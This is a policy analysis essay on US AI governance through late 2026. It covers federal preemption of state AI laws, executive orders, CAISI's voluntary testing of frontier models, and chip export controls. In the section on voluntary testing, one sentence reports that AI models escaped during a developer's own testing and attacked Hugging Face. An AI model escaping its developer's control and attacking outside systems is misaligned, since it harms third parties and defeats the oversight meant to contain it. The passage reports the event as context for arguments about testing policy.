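In November 2025 the White House and technology lobbyists tried again to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort and hoped to head off regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Trump publicly supported the effort. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the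 best place" for the measure, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

Nine days later Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told federal officials to look for ways to pressure the states, but the order itself did not override any state law. The table lists his main instructions and the legal problems Bullock identified that month.

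| Instruction | Who must carry it out | Main legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sue states over their AI laws | A new Justice Department task force | State laws rarely violate the Constitution's commerce clause unless they deliberately favour local businesses, and there is little federal AI regulation for them to conflict with |
| Deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | Commerce Department | Congress set a formula for sharing out the money and did not tie it to AI policy, though another part of the statute makes the department's decisions hard to challenge |
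| Consider withholding other grants | All agencies that make discretionary grants | Depends on how much freedom Congress gave each agency |
| Consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that overrides state ones | Federal Communications Commission | The commission regulates telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service |
| Explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A policy statement generally cannot preempt anything, and Colorado's law does not require false outputs |
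| Recommend a preemption law to Congress | White House advisers | Has no effect unless Congress passes it |

The recommendation to Congress had to exempt certain state laws, including those on child safety and state governments' own use of AI. Bullock pointed out that this exemption did not apply to the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

Sacks defended the order by citing the federal government's power over interstate commerce. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replied that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time", according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). Bergmayer's argument is stronger, because the Supreme Court took a similar view in a 2023 case about California's rules on pork. A state AI law that burdened only out-of-state companies would be vulnerable in court, but California's frontier law applies mainly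 to companies based in California.

Bullock expected the threat to funding to have more effect than the lawsuits. An estimated $21 billion or more in broadband money was at risk, and a state could wait years for a court to release it. But small, rural, conservative states need such money most, while California and New York can afford to do without it. The threat was therefore weakest against the states that were regulating frontier models. An earlier draft of the order attacked SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation. Trump's final version left out both passages and criticised only Colorado's law.

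Adam Billen of Encode, an opponent of the executive order, told NPR that even if judges overturned everything in it, states would "fear getting attacked directly by the Trump administration", according to LAist. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reported that some Republican governors and Trump supporters also considered the approach too broad and a giveaway to AI companies.

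Colorado may support Billen's view less than it first appears to. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's law, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. But Polis had wanted to get rid of the old law even before Trump's order, so the lawsuits may have changed little. Illinois passed its frontier law with mandatory audits several months after Trump signed the order.

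Trump had given the FTC 90 days, until early March, to issue its statement, but it did not publish even a draft for comment until July. In the draft, the FTC treated laws like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. The White House had published its recommendations to Congress in March, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

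### What the companies would accept by December 2026

OpenAI's position changed greatly in 15 months. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal law based on the California, New York and Illinois laws. Developers would have to test for severe risks, undergo independent audits, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models but could not block them. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks".

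In March 2025 OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation and asked for protection from liability. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company's later blueprint proposes mandatory duties, without blanket legal immunity for companies that comply. Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticizes OpenAI harshly, called the blueprint "a highly reasonable document".

He was still wary of the trade because the state laws were already weak compromises and Congress might weaken them further. A federal administration might then decline to enforce the new law, or enforce it only against companies it disliked. If the law preempted everything to do with frontier risk and Congress never returned to the subject, states would have given up a broad power for some modest transparency rules. These seem like good reasons to preempt only what the federal law covers. For example, if states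 lose the power to require incident reports, federal law should at least require them.

Since Amodei's article, Anthropic has accepted that a federal standard could supersede state laws, but it now wants that standard to require more than disclosure. The terms are still unsettled because the company has promised to revise the part of its leaked draft bill that deals with state law. Google had tied preemption to a national framework from the start. In 2025, Microsoft and Meta supported a moratorium that included no federal standard.

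Proposals in Congress have become narrower too. In June 2026 Trahan and Obernolte circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, limited preemption to functions the federal law would take over, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but let them keep their laws protecting children and their rules for the companies and people who use AI. Trahan's revision of 19 November would narrow this further to floor preemption, which allows states to set stricter requirements than the federal ones.

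A federal floor would let states have stricter laws, but someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective" than the federal one. New York's 72-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 30-day one. It is harder to rank a state law with a short deadline but a narrow definition of an incident against a federal law with a long deadline and a broad definition. Companies would probably take such questions to court, and they could face some of the uncertainty they wanted preemption to remove.

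The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections made Congress more likely to pass a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed, but Trump could still veto it. His order called for a federal framework that "must forbid" state laws that conflict with his policy, and a floor would leave many of those laws in place.

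## Government testing of advanced models

Most federal laws proposed so far would need officials who can test a frontier model and understand the results. In March 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI asked the White House for a body that could do this, but they disagreed about whether a company should ever have to submit to its tests.

### What a government test involves

Without a law requiring access, the government can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 let it examine models before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to explain how to make one. Testing the versions with weaker or no safeguards shows what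 the model could do for someone who got past them. Testers can use the finished product to find out how hard that would be.

Specialists then try to get dangerous help from the model. A biologist might ask it to fix a failed laboratory procedure, while a security expert might test whether it can break into a piece of software. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group that shares this work among experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Some of these experts can check answers that a company can't. A weapons scientist at the Energy Department knows which of a model's statements about nuclear devices are correct, but can't legally share that knowledge with most of the people who built the model. Such tests also need computers approved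 for classified material.

When a test finds no dangerous ability, the model may lack it, or the testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* therefore recommends that assessors disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they tried to draw out its abilities and how they checked the results.

The testers report their findings to the company, which decides what to fix and whether to release the model. The testers could block a release only if a law gave them that power, and Congress has not passed such a law.

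### The two designs of March 2025

Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the institute's agreements with companies. Under the proposal, NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, would develop national security tests with the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. Anthropic said the government would also need classified computing and a team that understood both AI and national security.

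Anthropic made compulsory testing conditional on evidence of critical national security risks. This is slightly circular, because much of that evidence would come from tests that companies had agreed to. A company with a worrying model could help delay compulsory testing by declining voluntary tests. But one cooperative developer might provide enough evidence to justify testing every company's models, since rivals often reach similar capabilities within months. Anthropic reported that its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development, and that voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes had confirmed this.

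Lehane proposed running OpenAI's voluntary partnership through a single "front door" in the Commerce Department, "perhaps" built by reimagining the AI Safety Institute, so that a company would not have to deal separately with every agency interested in its models. Agencies would set up testing sites on their own secure premises, and the new body would coordinate technical standards for evaluating models and protecting them from misuse.

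To attract members, OpenAI wanted the government to offer them classified intelligence about threats such as Chinese economic espionage, strong protection for any information they shared, easier government contracts, and protection from liability and some state laws.

These benefits gave companies a reason to cooperate even if they did not care for testing. Anthropic's design mostly lacked such an incentive. But OpenAI tied the benefits to participation, not to what testers found in a company's models. Officials who wanted to keep companies in the scheme would also have had a reason not to press them too hard.

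### The institute becomes CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute but changed its name and purpose. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes him complaining that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear whom the institute had limited, because its agreements with companies were voluntary.

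Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks, which the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) lists:

- act as the industry's main government contact for AI testing and research
- run unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities and of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons
- lead evaluations of American and adversary AI systems
- work with other agencies on evaluations and the methods for them
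- make voluntary agreements with companies
- help NIST write guidelines and secure American dominance of international AI standards

A month later, the AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI lead the government's evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, including nuclear and radiological weapons and new kinds of security flaws. CAISI would do this with security agencies and research institutions, and the government would try harder to recruit leading AI researchers. CAISI and NIST would also improve the government's ability to respond to AI incidents. The plan did not oblige any company to submit a model for testing, and only Congress could provide new money.

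| Request in March 2025 | Who asked | What the administration did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI Safety Institute | Anthropic; OpenAI suggested remaking it | Kept it as CAISI |
| Develop national security tests through NIST and other agencies | Anthropic | Adopted in CAISI's tasks and the Action Plan |
| Provide one voluntary contact point in the Commerce Department | OpenAI | Adopted |
| Evaluate foreign models | Both | Adopted |
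| Provide classified computing for tests | Anthropic | Assigned CAISI unclassified evaluations |
| Share threat intelligence with companies | Both | Did not include it in CAISI's tasks |
| Require tests if evidence shows critical risk | Anthropic | Did not adopt it |
| Protect participants from liability and state laws | OpenAI | Could not preempt state laws without Congress |

Both companies got much of what they wanted, but the outcome followed OpenAI's proposal on whether testing should be compulsory. Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for CAISI and urged the administration to keep investing in it. It also wanted CAISI to focus on the most acute national security risks.

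CAISI was still not authorised by law. The House Science Committee had approved a bill in 2024 to authorise a similar centre, but Congress had not enacted it. Lutnick could therefore change CAISI's purpose without asking Congress, and later officials could do the same.

### What the testers examined

OpenAI credits CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute with "concrete improvements" to its systems. They assessed the capabilities of OpenAI's frontier models and the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI does not specify the improvements in that account, but a company has little reason to exaggerate how much its safeguards needed fixing. Anthropic said CAISI had played a "leading role" in developing tests for biological risks.

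CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. It needed no agreement with the company because anyone can download the models. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) praised CAISI for publishing research on the models' security vulnerabilities and so helping American businesses avoid unsafe models.

CAISI can criticize a model it downloaded much more freely in public than one a developer lent it. If it embarrasses an American developer, the company can refuse to lend its next unreleased model. The public may therefore learn more from CAISI about Chinese models than about the American ones that most Americans use.

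CAISI's coverage of American developers grew slowly. On 5 May 2026, it announced new voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, eleven months after Lutnick told it to seek such agreements (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said the agreements would help it expand its work "at a critical moment" (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

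Chris Fall had only just arrived as CAISI director. The administration had pushed out his predecessor, Collin Burns, after four days because of Burns's ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. This turnover probably made it harder to recruit scientists and win companies' trust.

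### The executive order of June 2026

In April, Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. The announcement "set off alarm bells across Silicon Valley and Washington", according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Only about 40 organisations had access at first, and the NSA was reportedly using the model too.

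On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. These partners would get the model early to strengthen their defences.

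A May draft had allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted to cut this to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, to the officials whom the security agencies must consult. It did not mention CAISI.

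A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. In response, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials. He welcomed the NSA's expertise but asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside the agency and publish its research where possible.

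The NSA is a sensible choice for testing cyber capabilities because it knows a great deal about breaking into computer systems, and because publishing exactly which systems a model can break into would help attackers. But the order's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might never count as a covered frontier model, even though biological weapons were one of the main risks Anthropic raised in 2025.

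#### Whether the tests were really voluntary

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or "preclearance" of models. Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have done so, because Trump cited no statute allowing this and courts would quickly stop an attempt without one.

The government also found other ways to influence releases. Straight Arrow News reported that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block foreign users from its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group vetted by the government. The company said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

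The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that these two cases proved a supposedly voluntary programme was really a system of prior approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached much the same conclusion in August. That conclusion fairly describes the pressure on companies, but the order's testing framework did not yet exist in June. Commerce acted on Anthropic through a separate order, and OpenAI gave way to pressure. Both cases show that the government could restrict a release without a testing law, so making the tests voluntary on paper did little to protect companies from interference.

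Officials finished the framework on time, by 1 August, but kept it secret. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the White House did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how it would report the results. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials planned to brief companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, while companies left out might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

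Keeping particular test questions secret is easy to defend, since a developer could train its model to do well on them. It is much harder to see why the government should hide which models need testing, how long a review takes or who can see the results. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the secrecy. The White House had still not released the framework in mid-October.

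### OpenAI's plan for a stronger CAISI

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published its plan for a federal law that would make CAISI permanent, with its own funding and legal powers. CAISI's director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official. CAISI could hire quickly at competitive pay and use classified computing, and security agencies would immediately lend it staff and data.

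Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess their capabilities, safeguards and remaining risks, and recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty.

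OpenAI also recognised that tests before release would miss a lot. It wanted CAISI to certify outside assessors, who would periodically examine developers' security, the powerful models they used internally, and their progress towards AI that speeds up its own development. It proposed barring federal agencies from using frontier models that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation.

OpenAI now supported compulsory testing and wanted the classified computing and help from security agencies that Anthropic had requested 15 months earlier. The order gave OpenAI a new reason to prefer a strong CAISI, because without one it would now have to deal with the NSA rather than be left alone.

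The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency was the best protection against licensing. He worried that the order's classified process could turn into compulsory licensing. A company that can't see the threshold can't easily show that its model falls below it, so it may treat an official's suggestion as an instruction. If the rules were published, the company could cite them to object.

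The blueprint did not specify what should happen if CAISI found a model too dangerous to release. Mowshowitz expected the president and the security agencies to act if the warning was serious enough, even without specific authority. That is plausible after what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but it would repeat the improvised intervention that a testing law should prevent. If the government did not act, the main restraint on the developer would be bad publicity. That restraint would be weaker for the most dangerous findings, because CAISI might have to classify a result showing that a model could help build a weapon. The public would then see little of the evidence it needed to judge the developer's response.

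Under the missed-deadline rule, the public bears the consequences if CAISI is understaffed, whereas the opposite rule would shift them to developers. A short extension for models that had already shown worrying results might be a reasonable compromise, but OpenAI did not propose one.

### What voluntary testing achieved, and what it could not require

Voluntary testing produced useful results at fairly low cost. Testers confirmed a worrying trend in Claude's biological knowledge and helped OpenAI improve its safeguards. They could also work with models without safeguards, which a company might resist giving to an agency that could punish it. Companies would probably be less open with a regulator that could block releases, unless the law also specified what they had to share.

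But CAISI could not require a developer to provide a model, allow enough time to test it, fix what the testers found or let them publish the results. It also had no right to inspect models that a company used only internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during OpenAI's own testing, so an evaluation scheduled just before release might have come too late. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to take part, so their good experiences are weak evidence of how a reluctant developer would behave.

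The American framework could also limit testing by other governments. The administration had not published the framework's terms, so it was unclear whether a company that joined could still share its models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it could not, the UK AI Security Institute might lose early access to American models and be unable to give a second opinion on them.

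## Export controls on AI chips

Export controls on chips limit who can build an AI model, while government testers can examine a model only after it has been built. In 2025, Anthropic asked for light requirements on developers but strict controls on chips, and it argued publicly with Nvidia about those controls.

### Why chips, and how a licence works

Chips are much easier to keep track of than trained models, which are files a thief can copy, or research ideas, which spread through papers and departing staff. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for frontier AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and TSMC depends on machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can build. Developers also need a great many chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth roughly $1 billion, and was not an especially large buyer by American standards.

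Officials measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training models in 2023 and 2024, scores about 15,800.

An exporter needs a licence if a chip performs above a set level and is going to a restricted country or customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, reviews the application with other departments. Under a "presumption of denial" it nearly always refuses, while under "case-by-case review" it judges each sale individually. The restriction still applies after the chip is exported, so a buyer in Singapore may need another licence to send it on to China.

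The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in its last days, extending export controls on AI chips to most of the world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the earlier controls as a simple line around China and a handful of other countries. The new rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Japan and Germany could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other arms-embargoed countries remained cut off. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

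### Amodei's argument about DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 model led many people to conclude that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might even be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers were learning to do more with fewer resources. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion the same week in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

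He thought DeepSeek's progress was real but ordinary, because the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year and DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older. He also thought cheaper training would not reduce the demand for chips, since companies spend the savings on better models. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

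American companies would certainly have those chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and Amodei feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses and pull ahead. If China did not have them, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, even a temporary lead might become a lasting one. He called well-enforced export controls "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips".

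Amodei's own figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. If costs fall fourfold a year, a country with a quarter of the chips reaches any given level of AI capability about a year later. Controls therefore gain time, and the case for them depends on how much a year matters. Amodei thinks it could matter a great deal, because he expects AI to speed up its own development. Someone who expects AI to change armies and economies slowly, as electricity did, will think the year matters much less.

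Amodei also answered the objection that China can smuggle the chips it needs. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. DeepSeek's reported stock included H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023, and H20s, which were still legal. Any H100s must have been smuggled, although Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the rules. Amodei took this mix as a sign that the controls were working, since a company with unrestricted access would have bought only H100s.

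Three months later, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that American developers had increased their training computation about fivefold a year since late 2021, and Chinese developers only threefold. At those rates the gap grows more than fourfold in three years. The company attributed the slower Chinese growth to export controls. But the first major controls on AI chips came in October 2022, almost a year after the Chinese slowdown began, so they may have prolonged it but can't have started it.

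### Anthropic's four requests

Anthropic turned the argument into specific requests in its March 2025 submission to the White House.

The most important proposal was to control exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2024 for sale to China. The H20 is worse than the H100 at the first stage of training but very good at generating text. This ability had become more valuable because developers were increasingly using reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many written attempts at a problem and learns from those that succeed. A chip that looked harmless under the old rules was therefore now useful for training frontier models.

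According to press reports that Anthropic cited in April, Nvidia shipped about a million H20 chips to China in 2024, and Chinese companies then ordered another 1.3 million for $16 billion. China could have acquired Amodei's "millions of chips" legally, though they would have been less powerful.

Anthropic also wanted any country at high risk of chip smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The country would have to align its export controls with American ones, combat smuggling and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. DeepSeek was thought to own about 50,000 chips, so the chips from one such data centre, if diverted, could equip another company like it.

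A third request, from Anthropic, was to lower the limit on chip orders exempt from review. The diffusion rule let buyers in capped countries order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review, and these orders did not count towards the cap. Thirty shell companies ordering the maximum could collect 51,000 chips. Anthropic left the new limit to an existing committee of officials, who would have to weigh the risk of smuggling against the needs of ordinary businesses.

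Finally, it asked for more money for BIS, without naming a sum. The other requests depended on this one, because an agreement with a foreign government is of little use if no American official can visit the data centre and count the chips.

### Easier sales to everyone except China

OpenAI proposed keeping the three tiers but moving many more countries into the top one. Under the plan Lehane submitted, a country could qualify if it committed to "democratic AI", meaning AI used in ways that promote its citizens' freedoms, and posed little risk of chips leaking to China. The middle tier would shrink to countries with a history of letting chips leak, and the caps on each country would end. China and its allies would stay barred. Lehane described the rest of the world as a "Total Addressable Market", a business term for everyone who might buy a product.

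A commitment to democratic AI is much harder to check than the number of chips sold. A rich autocracy could sign a statement of principles, and Washington would then have to either allow a large sale or challenge the country's record on freedom. OpenAI's security conditions were more concrete. They could include bans on Huawei chips and on links with Chinese military and intelligence services, and a requirement that companies based in top-tier countries keep control of the data centres.

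OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed more about countries like Malaysia than about China itself. On China, OpenAI's Lehane suggested that controls could extend to chips needed for "large-scale inference and RL training", a description that fits the H20 fairly well, though he did not name it. Anthropic saw a data centre in Malaysia mainly as a place from which chips might reach China, whereas OpenAI saw a customer that might otherwise build on Chinese technology.

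Microsoft's Brad Smith argued in February that limits on middle-tier countries would push them towards Chinese suppliers, and AMD's Lisa Su made a similar point at the Senate hearing in May. Oracle's *America Last* (2025) called the diffusion rule "simply incomprehensible and unworkable".

Anthropic replied that the rule would also keep data centres in America. It argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build on a large scale both at home and abroad. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, shared part of this concern. They asked the administration to ensure that whatever replaced the rule still encouraged companies to keep most of their frontier training in the United States.

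### Nvidia's objections

Goldman (2025) reported in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* that Nvidia had attacked the diffusion rule as soon as it appeared. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that earlier controls were pushing American chipmakers out of China and that this rule would force them to "retreat from the rest of the world". He warned that Huawei would take their place because "our absence will not stop demand".

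In its April comment, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in a fake pregnancy bump and packed others alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed these accounts as "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company" and that the smuggling was well documented.

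PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* pointed out that both incidents happened. But the woman with the false bump was carrying about 200 Intel processors for ordinary computers. Another of Anthropic's examples, 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million that reached China through South Korea, was just as weak. Those chips averaged about $226 each, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100, so they were almost certainly not advanced AI chips.

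In its reply, Nvidia did not address the best example, an alleged $390 million fraud in Singapore involving servers that, according to Anthropic, were meant for DeepSeek. Smugglers don't need to hide servers if a shell company can order them and have them delivered. In November 2026 American and Singaporean authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A few weeks later Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, PBS News reported.

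Huang's warning about Huawei was more serious. Anthropic answered that Huawei's newest chip did only half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's best, and that only 20% of the chips in its leading earlier line were free of defects. A company that cannot meet demand in China is unlikely to supply much of Southeast Asia soon. But over ten years, sales in a home market without American competitors could fund a lot of improvement. Amodei was thinking mainly about the next two or three years and Huang about the long-term market, so their disagreement over chips is partly about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

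### What the government did

The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025. This had been Anthropic's main request, and the company welcomed it. In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, on which two of Anthropic's other requests depended. In July the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales. Anthropic objected to this reversal in its otherwise positive response to the AI Action Plan.

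By January 2026 the administration was ready to consider allowing sales to China of Nvidia's H200, whose total processing performance is more than six times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. An American laboratory must test every shipment, and the seller must show that the Chinese buyer screens its remote users. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the computing power exported may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.

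That cap is a ratio, so the permitted quantity grows with American sales. If Nvidia sold two million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send a million to China. This might preserve an American lead, but it would not stop China from getting the millions of chips that Amodei had wanted to deny it.

Remote access was another large gap in the controls. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent access to one in Malaysia. Anthropic did not include remote access in its March 2025 requests, but in April it asked for the agreements with high-risk countries to cover it.

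A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed the gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. That is about 760 H100s, less than half the order the diffusion rule would have allowed without review. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

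The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, though it largely exempts American companies operating there. It formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model files, which Anthropic had wanted to keep in some form. The new rule suits Microsoft better than the diffusion rule did, because Microsoft can build in Malaysia without a cap. It also addresses some of Anthropic's concerns about smuggling.

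Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. Meanwhile, senators were proposing to let Congress review chip licences, have the Commerce Department track chips, and compel allies to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

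### Does a lead make a deal with China easier?

In his 2025 essay, Amodei hoped that America and its allies might take a "commanding and long-lasting lead" over China. By late 2026 he also wanted an agreement with China. On 6 December 2026 he wrote that the American industry should not pause AI development unless China did too. He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but added that "we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). The pause would also have to be verifiable (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026).

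These aims can fit together. A country two years ahead can spend some of that time on safety, while one level with its rival will worry that any delay means defeat. A country that cannot buy enough chips also has a reason to negotiate, and the other side can offer it access to them. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* had outlined a broader version of this strategy, in which democracies first secure an advantage and then offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that cooperate. Controls could also help with verification, because inspectors checking whether anyone is training a forbidden model would start by finding the chips.

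Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A pause that left the chip controls in force would do roughly that, since it would preserve America's lead and its means of extending it. Amodei wrote in a footnote that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the scientific and medical benefits of AI, but no government would rely on such an assurance from a rival country's executive for its security. The controls could also make a deal harder to verify over time, because they encourage China to make its own chips, which American officials cannot easily count.

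Salib wants America to use the threat of throttling China to get an agreement that binds both sides, rather than give up its advantage. I find this more convincing than treating the lead as useful in itself, because a restriction gives bargaining power only if the other side can do something to have it lifted. In their March 2025 submissions, OpenAI described how a middle-tier country could earn promotion but gave China no such path, and Anthropic did not mention one either.

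The diplomacy of 2026 is only weak evidence for either view. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met in November, in the same week that the remote access rule took effect, and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chip controls evidently do not rule out every agreement, but neither promise required either country to slow down or give up any chips.

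Trying to keep good relations with China can also weaken the controls. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back restrictions related to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. When the administration opened the way to H200 sales in January, it set conditions for sellers and their customers but did not ask the Chinese government for any commitment on AI safety in return.

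## International institutions for AI

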